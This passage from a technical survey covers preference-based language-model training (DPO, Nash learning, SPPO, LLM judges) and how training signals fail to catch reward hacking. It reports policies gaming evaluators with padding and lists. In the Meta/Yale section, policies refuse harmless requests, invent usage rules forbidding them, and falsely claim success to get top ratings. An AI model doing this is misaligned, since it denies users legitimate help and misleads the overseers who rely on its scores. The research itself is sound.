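The implicit reward also measures change relative to the reference policy, which may have been badly wrong. Suppose the reference policy is 100 times as likely to write the loser as the winner, and training reduces this to 10 times. With β at 0.1, the winner's implicit reward is 0.23 higher than the loser's, so the comparison counts as correct even though the policy is still more likely to write the loser. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that DPO and RLHF can have different objectives in such cases, with DPO optimising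 the policy's advantage over the reference instead of its agreement with human preferences.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example of a model that ranks answers well but cannot write correct ones. They trained it on pairs of routes through a network of points, where the correct route visited every point once and returned to the start. On new networks, its implicit reward picked the correct route 99.3% of the time, but the model never wrote a correct route itself, even for the networks it had trained on. The model had learned to distinguish correct routes from incorrect ones, but it remained very unlikely to generate either.

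### A shift common to both responses

The loss compares two responses, so it hardly changes when training affects both in the same way. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, October 2026) shows that such a shared change can destroy a model's ability to write while its rankings of responses keep improving.

At each position in a text, a language model computes a list of numbers called the final hidden state. Its output layer converts this into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring token is the most likely to come next. Li and colleagues ran the same texts through a model before and after preference training and recorded how each hidden state changed. The average change, which they call the common-mode offset, pointed in nearly the same direction for different prompts, and for winning and losing responses.

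They added the offset alone to the original model to measure its effect on the loss. In one Llama-2 run, this lowered the average log-probability per token by 14.5 nats for winning responses and 15.2 nats for losing ones. The average margin between them changed by only 0.7 nats, even though both became millions of times less likely per token.

The offset adds a fixed amount to each token's score at every position. If the amount added to one token is larger than the lead that the model's original choice had over it, that token gets the highest score instead. Li and colleagues call the ratio of the added amount to the lead the dose. If the dose is above 1 in most positions, the model may write the same token over and over.

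In their main experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four driving decisions, ranked by how severe the consequences would be. After 504 steps, the model picked the best decision in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists, but 96% of its written samples were degenerate, and almost all of those repeated the meaningless token "textt". Of 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 14 collapsed in this way, or into variations on a single word, within six times as much training.

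There is strong evidence that the offset causes the collapse. Adding it to an untrained copy of the model made the token take over on every held-out prompt, while random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the offset's effect from the collapsed model's token scores reduced the share of degenerate samples from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

However, the main experiment produced these collapses with a different loss from standard DPO. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token, with no reference policy. Li and colleagues also compared several losses on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers with AI ratings. SimPO, a popular variant of DPO, scores responses the same way, also without a reference policy, but requires the preferred response's score to exceed the other's by a set margin. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B. The win rate is against the model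 before preference training, according to the public reward model Skywork-Reward-V2.

| Loss | Training length | Margin at which the loss levels off (nats per token) | Dose | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 1× | 2.4 | 0.33 | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
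| DPO | 1× | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

The margin at which the loss levels off explains most of the difference. A DPO-style loss has almost no effect once β times the score difference reaches about 5. With the per-token loss and β at 0.12, the score difference must reach 5/0.12, or about 42 nats, on every token. DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole response, which averaged 182 tokens in this dataset, so with β at 0.1 it needs a difference of only 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 nats per token. The per-token loss still caused collapse when Li and colleagues added a reference policy, so the reference policy is not what protects DPO.

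SimPO's low win rate after the shorter training had a different cause. Its samples often degenerated into strings of unrelated words, which a count of repetitions doesn't detect.

### Ranking accuracy and an outside judge

On the driving data, the share of held-out pairs that the models ordered correctly levelled off at 0.93 to 0.97 within 300 to 500 steps. The margin kept growing after that and became three or four times as large. Both statistics looked good even in runs that were about to collapse.

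On UltraFeedback, accuracy was much lower, at 0.63 to 0.76. Li and colleagues compared 17 Llama-2 runs on this dataset, using two public reward models as outside judges. The more accurately a run ranked held-out responses, the less often its samples outscored the original model's. The rank correlation between accuracy and win rate was −0.78 with Skywork-Reward-V2 as judge and −0.79 with ArmoRM.

Much of the overall correlation reflects the difference between gentle and aggressive losses, so it doesn't mean that better ranking makes a policy worse. The 17 runs used different losses and fall into two groups. Six runs, including all three DPO runs, won at least half of their comparisons according to Skywork-Reward-V2 and had accuracies of 0.63 to 0.66. The other 11 won at most 26% and had accuracies of 0.67 to 0.76. Within the second group, the published figures give a correlation of only about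 −0.3.

A comparison within one method is more convincing. Li and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B model with SimPO, using its official settings. Tripling the length of training raised ranking accuracy from 0.67 to 0.75, but the win rate against the starting model fell from 63% to 34%. ArmoRM gave almost the same win rates. A developer who chose between these two policies by ranking accuracy would have picked the worse one. Both outside judges were scalar reward models, so this check on training without a reward score still relied on reward scores.

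Li and colleagues suggest monitoring the offset as an early signal. Anyone with the weights from before and after training can compute it and list the tokens it favours most. The researchers took snapshots every 50 steps for nine base models. In seven, the token that eventually took over was among the eight most favoured up to 1,200 steps before it did so.

They found this by looking back over completed runs, already knowing which token to look for, so it isn't clear how often the signal would raise a false alarm in a live run. In Llama-3.2-3B, the dose reached 2.75, but the samples stayed nearly as fluent as the original model's. The signal can also miss real damage. In the official SimPO runs, the dose rose only from 0.15 to 0.19 as the win rate fell by almost half. The offset more than doubled in size in those runs, but it tripled in the DPO runs, where the win rate barely changed.

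The margin is no better as a stopping rule, because the level at which one token began to dominate differed between two generations of the same model family. It was 13 to 27 nats in OLMo-3 and 44 to 59 nats in OLMo-2. The experiments concern text that breaks down, so they don't show whether the offset would reveal a fluent policy that flatters its users.

### Inspecting the implicit reward

A defender of DPO can reply that the implicit reward still gives auditors something to inspect. It can be computed for any text, including text the policy would never write, with one pass through the policy and one through the reference policy. Zang and colleagues audited DPO-trained models in the same way as ordinary reward models. When the reference policy wasn't available, they used the policy's log-probability alone. Hahm and colleagues' keyword test also worked on a DPO policy.

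The implicit reward is often less reliable than a separate reward model. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from the same six language models, with the same data and loss. The separate reward models were usually more accurate on ordinary test data and on paraphrased or translated responses. On maths and code, which were not in the training data, the implicit rewards did as well or better. The researchers attribute the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on the probability of each particular token, whereas a separate reward model scores its internal representation of a response. Raising the implicit reward for one response can leave the reward for a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. An auditor who rewrites a response to test for a bias may therefore be measuring the effect of the new wording rather than the bias.

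A more basic problem is that developers can audit a frozen reward model before they train any policy on it, but they can't usefully do this with DPO's implicit reward. The implicit reward is zero for every text at the start of training, because the policy and the reference policy are identical, and it changes with each training step. By the time an auditor finds an error in it, the policy has already learned that error.

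Nor can the implicit reward serve as an independent check on the policy. Putting it into the formula for the best policy gives

π_ref(y) · exp(log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]) = π(y)

The policy is therefore always exactly optimal for its own implicit reward, however bad its responses are. A cut-off at zero doesn't help either, because a response scores zero when it is as likely as it was before training. An excellent answer that the reference policy already gave reliably would score about zero.

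Testing the implicit reward on a fixed set of responses also has a limit, which applies to separate reward models too. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove that developers who remove one bias from a reward cannot tell from scores on a fixed test set whether the repair succeeded, shifted the policy to another bias, or made its answers worse.

They demonstrated such a shift by training a small Llama model using reinforcement learning, with a separate reward model and a length penalty. The Llama model's answers became shorter, as intended. But it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, which did not happen without the penalty. Its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same.

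Lamparth and colleagues also prove that, for both DPO and RLHF, developers can tell these outcomes apart by measuring several features of the trained policy's own responses along with the responses' true quality. They recommend reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy together with correctness. They surveyed 30 published bias repairs and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had worked.

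## Nash learning from human feedback: hacking a preference model

DPO leaves auditors with no evaluator to test before training starts. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed as an alternative to RLHF, provides one. Developers train a preference model on human comparisons, freeze it, and then train the policy to write responses that the model predicts people will prefer to alternatives. Auditors can test the preference model before policy training by giving it pairs of responses to compare. But the policy may find and exploit errors in the preference model, and overseers may not notice because they have no reward curve to plot.

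### The preference game

Munos and colleagues treat training as a game between two policies. Each policy writes a response to the same prompt, and the preference model returns the probability that the first response is better. The average of this probability over prompts and responses is the first policy's payoff, P(π beats π′). The second policy's payoff is 1 − P(π beats π′), so whatever one policy gains, the other loses. The aim is to find the policy with the best worst case:

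π* = argmax over π of [min over π′ of P(π beats π′)]

No policy can guarantee a win rate above one half, because it wins only half the time against an identical copy of itself. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that some policy does guarantee one half. If both players use that policy, neither can gain by changing, so it is a Nash equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when one response beats every other by a majority. Otherwise, the equilibrium spreads probability over at least three responses. If annotators' rankings are random, such a winner becomes rare as the number of responses n grows. With three annotators, the probability that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n.

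Munos and colleagues also define a version of the game that penalises drift from the reference policy μ:

payoff = P(π beats π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ)

The training objective penalizes each policy for drifting from the reference policy, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. One reason "Nash Learning from Human Feedback" gives for the penalty is that a preference model may be less accurate on responses unlike those of the reference policy.

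### How Nash-MD and Nash-EMA choose an opponent

At each training step, the policy writes one response and an opponent writes the other. The preference model's output is the policy's reward. Munos and colleagues give two algorithms, which differ in how they choose the opponent.

In Nash-MD, named after an optimisation method called mirror descent, the opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. Its probability for a response is proportional to

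π(y)^(1−β) · μ(y)^β

where β is now a mixing weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the current policy gives a response probability 0.64, the reference policy gives it 0.01, and β is 0.5. The mixture gives it 0.08 before rescaling, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.325. The opponent therefore seldom writes responses that the reference policy would avoid. For an idealised policy stored as a table of probabilities, Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game, with a KL divergence that shrinks at least as fast as 1/T after T steps.

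In Nash-EMA, the opponent is a network whose weights are an exponential moving average of the policy's past weights, so recent versions count most. This approximates fictitious play, a method from the 1950s in which each player responds to the mixture of all its opponent's past strategies. That mixture converges to the equilibrium, though the latest strategy may keep circling it. Storing every past version of a language model would take too much memory, so Nash-EMA averages their weights instead.

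Munos and colleagues compared these choices on summarisation, with PaLM 2 as the outside judge. The table gives each policy's win rates against the reference policy and against a policy trained by ordinary RLHF.

| Opponent in training | Against the reference policy | Against the RLHF policy |
|---|---|---|
| Itself (β = 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
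| Nash-MD, β = 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| The reference policy (β = 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% |
| Nash-EMA, faster average | 97.0% | 46.8% |
| Nash-EMA, slower average | 96.1% | 32.0% |

The policy that trained only against the reference policy beat it least often. It may have run out of useful feedback once it was winning almost every comparison, or it may have learned to exploit the preference model in ways that PaLM 2 didn't reward. We can't tell which from these figures. Overseers still face an awkward choice, because of the opponents used here, only the fixed one gives a training win rate whose meaning stays constant, and training against it produced the worst policy.

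### Why preferences might resist hacking

In reviewing earlier work, Munos and colleagues suggest that optimising preferences directly has "the potential to avoid reward hacking", but they don't test this. Their closest supporting argument is that a preference model depends less than a reward model does on which responses developers compared.

Munos and colleagues therefore expect that developers can keep a preference model through several rounds of training and add new comparisons to it, whereas they would have to relearn a reward model each time. This is an advantage when the policy stays among responses that people have compared, but not for pairs missing from the data. Optimisation tends to move the policy towards those pairs, because the policy is rewarded for satisfying the preference model even when the model mistakenly prefers some unusual kind of answer.

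### Two meanings of "exploitable"

In game theory, a policy is exploitable if another policy beats it under the given preference model. The term can also describe a preference model whose errors let a policy win. Reaching the Nash equilibrium removes only the first kind of exploitability.

A policy can be exploitable even when its evaluator has no errors. Munos and colleagues give an example in which Bradley-Terry scores of 0, log 9 and log 2 for three responses match people's preferences exactly. Suppose some restriction forces the policy to give y1 twice as often as y2. The highest average score, 0.73, then comes from giving y1 two thirds of the time and y2 one third. A policy that always gives y3 averages only 0.69. But y3 beats y1 with probability 2/3 and y2 with probability 2/11, so the lower-scoring policy wins

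2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/11 = 0.505

of its comparisons with the higher-scoring one. Training for the highest score would have produced a policy that loses slightly more often than it wins, and the preference game avoids this.

The opposite case matters more for hacking. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one plain and one padded with repetition. People prefer the plain answer 70% of the time, but the preference model, trained on too few examples, gives the padded answer an 80% chance of winning. The equilibrium policy always writes the padded answer because no other policy can beat it under the preference model, even though most people would prefer the plain one.

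The theorem of Liu and colleagues shows that even a small error of this kind can completely determine what the policy outputs. If a trick makes one response beat every other response more than half the time, even just 51%, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is to always give that response.

### The duality gap

Researchers measure how close a policy is to equilibrium with the duality gap. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies the preference game to image generators, defines it as

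gap(π) = max over π₁ of J(π₁, π) − min over π₂ of J(π, π₂)

where J is the first policy's payoff. Without a KL penalty, the first term is the win rate w of the strongest rival, and the second is π's own win rate against that rival, 1 − w. The gap is therefore 2w − 1. It is zero when no rival wins more than half the time, and 0.2 when the best rival wins 60%.

In the example with the padded answer, suppose training starts from a policy that always writes the plain one. The preference model's gap then falls steadily while the answers get worse:

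| Share of padded answers | Gap under the preference model | Gap under people's preferences | People preferring the policy to its starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 40% |
| 100% | 0 | 0.4 | 30% |

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, nevertheless calls a small gap "a formal certificate of approximate alignment". A small gap shows that training has nearly solved the game that the preference model defines, but it doesn't show whether that game represents what people want. Other mathematical results also take the preference model as given. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), for instance, proves a bound on the gap in terms of the policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium of whatever preference model the developers supply.

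The gap is also hard to measure for a language model, because the definition requires the strongest rival among all possible policies. Developers can train a rival and count its wins, which gives a lower limit on the gap. If they don't find a strong rival, they may just not have searched well enough.

### Long answers and lists

The best direct evidence of preference hacking comes from Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. For summarisation, the policy had 770 million parameters and the preference and reward models had 3 billion. For conversation, the policy, preference and reward models all had 8 billion.

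The researchers compared Nash-EMA with DPO and with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, which they ran with a scalar reward model. They also tested two pessimistic methods of their own, P3O and PRPO, which assume that the evaluator may be wrong wherever the human data leave room for doubt. The evaluator is a preference model in P3O and a reward model in PRPO. Gemini 1.5 Flash compared each policy's responses with those of the reference policy, judging every pair in both orders. The researchers tuned each method for the best result with this judge.

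On the conversation task, Nash-EMA and REINFORCE wrote answers about 40 to 50% longer than the pessimistic methods, P3O and PRPO, did. More than half of Nash-EMA's answers and nearly all of REINFORCE's were lists, while P3O and PRPO stayed closer to the share of lists in the human data. In one example chosen by Gupta and colleagues, a user who had asked about the biggest lake in the world ended with "Thank you!" The reference policy replied "You're welcome," while Nash-EMA wrote a paragraph about the size, depth and coastline of the Caspian Sea.

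DPO, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA all produced longer summaries than the pessimistic methods. Nash-EMA's win rate with Gemini levelled off below that of the pessimistic methods, a milder failure than DPO's, whose win rate fell substantially during training.

An overseer who watched only the training evaluator would have missed this. Gupta and colleagues plotted each policy's win rate against the reference policy according to the original, frozen preference or reward model. This anchor win rate, the most obvious replacement for a reward curve, improved steadily for every method, even where the win rate with Gemini as judge did not. REINFORCE did better than the pessimistic methods on this measure and worse with Gemini. In runs with a weak KL penalty, its training win rate stayed close to 1 while its win rate with Gemini kept falling.

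The outside judge, Gemini, also favoured long answers, which hid part of the problem. On the conversation task, Nash-EMA matched the pessimistic methods' win rates against the reference policy and did well in direct comparisons with them. When the researchers changed the judge's prompt to ask for answers that were helpful but not overly verbose, P3O and PRPO did far better against Nash-EMA. The summarisation prompt had described the judge from the start as someone who prefers "very short and high quality summaries". These instructions probably explain some of the difference between the two tasks, and the pessimistic methods' advantage on summaries may depend partly on the request for brevity. Readers can count the lists and read the unwanted geography lesson themselves, so that evidence doesn't depend on a judge.

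KL divergence was not a clear warning sign either. Gupta and colleagues write that on summarisation REINFORCE stayed closer to the reference policy than the pessimistic methods, P3O and PRPO, even though REINFORCE was the one that inflated the length of its summaries. In the caption of the relevant graph, however, the pessimistic methods have the lower divergence. The text seems more plausible, because REINFORCE's KL penalty was 10,000 times as strong. If the text is right, a limit on KL would have stopped the better policies first.

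### Pessimism about a response nobody has seen

Gupta and colleagues show that the natural way to prevent hacking can go badly wrong. The method is to collect every preference model that fits the human data about equally well and train the policy for the worst of them. In their example with three responses, the data show that y1 always beats y2. Nobody has compared y3 with either, so the probability that y1 beats y3 could be anything from 0 to 1.

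A pessimistic policy must account for an adversary that chooses both the opponent and the unknown preferences. Suppose the policy outputs y1 with probability a and y3 with probability c.

If the opponent always gives y3, then in the worst case y3 beats every other response. The policy then scores only when it also gives y3 and ties, for an average of 0.5c.

If the opponent always gives y1, the worst case is that y1 beats y3. The policy then scores only when it also gives y1, so its average score is 0.5a.

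The policy's guaranteed payoff is the smaller of 0.5a and 0.5c. It maximizes this payoff, at 0.25, by setting both a and c to 0.5 and never giving y2. A method intended to make the policy cautious therefore makes it give an unseen response half the time. If people always prefer y1 to y3, a policy that gave only y1 would beat this one 75% of the time.

Pessimism about scalar rewards usually has the opposite effect, because an unseen response gets a low score and the policy avoids it. A preference model has no single low value to assign, because the worst case for y3 is that it loses when the policy gives it and wins when the opponent gives it.

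The fix is to restrict the opponent to responses that the data cover. In the example, the opponent can then choose only y1 or y2. By always giving y1, the policy guarantees itself at least 0.5, and moving any probability to y3 lowers that guarantee.

Gupta and colleagues prove a general version. Against any rival that the data cover well, the policy's win rate under people's true preferences is at least

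1/2 − 2√(Cε)

Here ε measures how much the plausible preference models disagree about pairs like those in the data, and C, which is at least 1, measures how far the rival may stray from those pairs. The guarantee is useful only when the models agree very closely. With C = 1 and an average disagreement of 0.01, the guaranteed win rate is only 30%. The guarantee also doesn't cover rivals outside the data, some of which may be better.

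### P3O and its reward-based twin

P3O, short for Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization, approximates this idea for language models. The policy competes against a moving average of its past versions, as in Nash-EMA, and the algorithm can mix this opponent with the policy that produced the human data. The preference model also changes during training:

policy maximises: P(policy beats opponent) − β · KL from the reference policy

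preference model minimises: P(policy beats opponent) + λ · departure from the original preference model on pairs like those in the data

Suppose the original preference model favours lists because of a few examples. As the policy writes more lists, training pushes the preference model to lower their chance of winning. The model can make this change with little penalty if few human comparisons involve lists, but if many show that people want them, the penalty λ limits the change and the preference remains. The policy therefore keeps only gains that the data can support when the preference model is trained against it.

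PRPO does the same with a reward model, converting its scores to win probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula. Both methods used the same judge and the same kind of pessimism, so they allow an unusually close comparison between a reward model and a preference model. P3O did better, which Gupta and colleagues take as evidence for general preference models. The result counts in favour of dropping the scalar reward, at least for the quality of the trained policy.

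P3O's success is stronger evidence for the changing preference model than for the restricted opponent. In the language-model experiments, the researchers tried several amounts of mixing with the data policy, but their final runs used none because the reference policy was already similar to the data policy and mixing made no difference. Their evidence for the restriction comes from a game with three responses, where they could search a grid of policies and preference models. The restriction worked well when the rarely sampled response was bad, particularly when the data almost never included it. When the rare response was good, the ordinary Nash policy sometimes did better.

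P3O removes an advantage that Nash learning had over DPO for auditors, because the evaluator that trains the policy is no longer frozen. An audit of the original evaluator covers only the starting point, and win rates at steps 1,000 and 10,000 come from different models. Developers can keep a frozen copy to measure against, but REINFORCE looked better than P3O on that measure.

### Overoptimisation in self-play

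*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduced SPPO, a popular method for the same game. It has the policy compete against its latest version and updates each response's probability by the rule

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η × win rate against the current policy)

where η sets the step size. With η = 1, a response that wins 80% of its comparisons gains a factor of e^0.3, or 1.35, over one that wins 50%. If those win rates stayed the same for nine iterations, the factor would reach about 15. The rule compounds mistaken preferences in the same way as correct ones, and SPPO has no penalty for drifting from the reference policy.

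In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) extended SPPO from its usual three iterations to nine. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct as the policy and used PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, as the evaluator. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with and without its correction for length.

| Iteration | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate | Answer length relative to iteration 1 |
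|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 24.0% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 29.2% | 29.8% | 1.14 |
| 6 | 28.0% | 31.0% | 1.35 |
| 8 | 22.9% | 28.3% | 1.49 |
| 9 | 24.5% | 28.6% | 1.89 |

The length-corrected win rate peaked at the third iteration and by the eighth had fallen below its level after the first. The raw win rate hardly changed from the third iteration to the ninth, while the answers became two thirds longer. As with Gemini, win rates from an outside judge would have shown a plateau without a correction for length. The training signal would have been even less informative, because a policy's average win rate against itself is always one half.

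Tang and colleagues then added penalties for drift from the reference policy, calling the method RSPO. Their best version combined two forms of KL divergence. Reverse KL, the usual form, mainly penalises responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. Forward KL penalises the policy for no longer producing responses that the reference policy does. After three iterations, the corrected win rate was 35.4%, against 29.2% for the best of the nine SPPO iterations. The answers were about 6% longer than those of the published SPPO policy at the same stage, so the penalty didn't work just by keeping them short. The penalty needed tuning, as the win rate was 32.2% when the forward penalty was one tenth as strong.

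These results are in some tension with those of Gupta and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty strong enough to prevent hacking also held quality down. But Tang and colleagues compared a tuned penalty with no penalty, whereas Gupta and colleagues compared tuned penalties with a method that targets the evaluator's uncertainty. A KL penalty may well be better than none and still be a crude way to prevent hacking.

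A small numerical game in *RSPO* illustrates how training can succeed at solving the wrong problem. One player chooses a number y to maximise a payoff, and the other chooses y′ to minimise it:

payoff = (α/2)y′² + (y′ − 1)(y − 1) − (α/2)y²

The true preferences have α = 2, but the players train on a faulty version with α = 1. Setting each player's derivative to zero gives a true equilibrium of y = −0.2 and y′ = 0.6, and a faulty one of y = 0 and y′ = 1. Better optimisation brings the players closer to the faulty equilibrium, while a penalty that pulls them back towards their starting point can leave them nearer the true one. But Tang and colleagues chose a starting point on the opposite side of the true equilibrium from the faulty one, so some pull back was bound to help. A real reference policy might not be on that side.

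Hacking may not be the only cause of SPPO's decline. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) compared algorithms by their duality gaps and found that SPPO failed to reach equilibrium even after an extensive search for good settings, because its optimisation was slow and unstable. A policy can get worse because training is heading for an equilibrium that rewards bad answers, or because it isn't reaching any equilibrium. Tang and colleagues didn't report duality gaps for their language models, so their results don't show how much each contributed, but the growing length suggests that the policy was following a consistent preference rather than changing at random.

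Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, traced some of SPPO's instability to a particular error. PairRM often gave one response a very high chance of beating another that meant almost the same thing, and SPPO then trained the policy hard on a difference that hardly existed. Their correction uses a separate model to measure the similarity S between the two responses, from 0 to 1, and shrinks the win rate towards one half:

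corrected win rate = 1/2 + (1 − S)(win rate − 1/2)

If two responses have a similarity of 0.95, a win rate of 0.9 becomes 0.52. A second change to the training loss keeps the policy's internal representations of the two responses apart. Together, the two changes avoided the decline and gave a length-corrected win rate of 47.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with Llama-3-8B.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the corrected preferences still define a game of the same kind, and that the duality gap of the average policy shrinks towards zero. SPPO has a similar guarantee for the uncorrected game, so convergence isn't a reason to prefer either. The argument for the correction is that similar responses should be treated similarly. This is sensible for two paraphrases, but two solutions to a maths problem that differ only in the final number would also look very similar, and the correction would discard most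 of a correct preference between them.

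## Training against a pairwise language-model judge: the Meta and Yale experiment

The evaluator in the SPPO runs was a small model that gave no reasons for its choices. Larger language models that reason before deciding make fewer mistakes on fixed test sets. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues from Meta and Yale (2026) tested whether such judges also train better policies. They worked mostly with pointwise judges, then repeated the main comparison with pairwise ones.

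### Training small judges to copy a large one

The design follows Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiment, with a language model in place of the gold reward model. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering. It rated answers from Tulu 3 on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of these ratings to train smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

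The non-reasoning judges learned to output a rating immediately. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and ratings, a step called distillation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for ratings close to the gold judge's.

Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies that started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen3-4B. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, during which the gold judge rated the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

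### Pointwise judges

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most eventually received the maximum rating of 9 from their training judge, while the gold judge's ratings rose and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the decline, but even the 14B judge did not prevent it. The team also tried a KL penalty at four strengths with the 14B judge, and the policy hacked the judge at all four.

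With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold ratings rose together with the training ratings, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. On a plot of proxy and gold scores, these runs look successful.

The researchers then read 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge, and found the same strategy throughout. The model refused the request, invented a usage rule that forbade it, marked the answer as finished, and added a note praising the refusal. In one case, the user asked for a harmless essay about good habits. The gold judge's reasoning repeated the invented rule as if it were real, and the judge gave the refusal a 9.

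The judge's prompt already included an instruction to treat adversarial outputs as very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times to target this pattern, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The table shows how closely some of the judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test set. A score of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold | Policies according to the gold judge |
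|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Severe hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, given grading criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Similar hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned without distillation | 85.1 | Similar hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned without distillation | 86.0 | Similar hacking |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | Very high ratings |
| 8B, distilled reasoning | 89.3 | Very high ratings |

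Both successful judges were trained on the gold judge's reasoning. Agreement on the test set doesn't explain the outcomes, since the 4B distilled judge agreed with the gold judge less often than either 14B judge did. The length of the gold judge's reasoning also mattered. An 8B judge distilled from reasoning that averaged about 43 tokens led to worse hacking than one distilled from 200-token reasoning, and neither matched the judge that used nearly 1,000 tokens.

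Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising a judge's reasoning can be critical. A less flattering explanation for the high ratings is that a judge trained to reason like the gold judge picks up the same flaws, so an output that exploits one judge also works on the other. The shared errors that Afrin and Shihab describe would then come from the training method. The invented usage policies fit this explanation better, at least for the late surge in ratings. The slow early rise may include some real improvement.

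### Pairwise judges

In the pairwise experiment, the gold judge picked the better of two answers, and the team trained two Qwen3-8B judges on its choices, one with reasoning and one without. Before this training, Qwen3-8B agreed with the gold judge on 79.8% of test pairs without reasoning and 85.0% with it. After training, agreement rose to 90.0% and 94.8%, so the reasoning judge made about half as many errors as the non-reasoning one.

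The policy, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's reward was the share of the others that it beat.

The judge had to compare every pair in the group, so training took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge. A pointwise run of 1,200 steps took around 120 hours, so a pairwise run of the same length would take about a month. The team ran no larger pairwise experiments for this reason. The results come from one base policy and one judge size.

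### Progress measured against GPT-4o

The mean reward in each group is always one half, so Liu and colleagues could not use it to track progress. Instead, they had both the training judge and the gold judge compare the policy's answers with GPT-4o's during validation.

The outcome matched that of the pointwise experiment. According to the gold judge, the policy trained on the non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking, while the one trained on the reasoning judge performed strongly.

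A win rate against GPT-4o stops distinguishing between policies once they win nearly every comparison, as with Munos and colleagues' summarisation policies.

Validation also uses different opponents from training. In training, an answer competes with others from the same policy. Late in the run, they may all use the same trick, and the answer that uses it most heavily may win, which would push the policy towards more and more extreme versions. In validation, a mild version might already beat GPT-4o's ordinary answers almost every time, so the validation curve would not show the escalation. One output that the team published repeats its false endings and claims of success dozens of times. Competition between similar answers might produce this repetition, but one example can't establish the cause.

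A win rate also doesn't show why an answer won. If a policy wins by making GPT-4o's answer appear to break the user's instructions, that win counts the same as one earned by a better answer.

### Close to o3 on a public benchmark

Liu and colleagues also tested the policies on Arena-Hard-V2, which has 500 hard real-world prompts, many about software or maths, and 250 creative writing prompts. GPT-4.1 compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, o3-mini for the hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. The table shows scores with and without the benchmark's style correction, which is meant to separate an answer's style from its content.

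| Model | Hard prompts, corrected | Hard prompts, raw | Creative writing, corrected | Creative writing, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 86.8 | 80.8 | 92.4 | 89.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 86.2 | 97.2 | 90.8 | 99.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise reasoning judge | 39.1 | 34.4 | 89.6 | 85.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.6 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 67.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 8.2 | 8.7 | 36.4 | 31.8 |

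The pairwise policy ranked first on both sets without the correction. With it, the policy ranked second to o3 on both, though the difference on the hard prompts was within the margin of error. GPT-4.1, the judge, scored this small model's answers far above its own. A tuned Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 8.2 on the hard prompts, so a score of 86.2 from a related model with 8 billion parameters should have raised suspicion before anyone read an output.

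The style correction took 11 points off the policy's raw score on the hard prompts. It adjusts for how answers look, but it cannot detect text that misleads the judge about the task.

On the hard prompts in Arena-Hard-V2, the policy trained on pairwise comparisons did much better than the one trained on pointwise ratings. The benchmark also compares responses in pairs, so the first policy's training more closely resembled the test. But that policy was also trained with a larger judge, with 8 billion parameters instead of 4 billion, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

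### Tricks that need a rival answer

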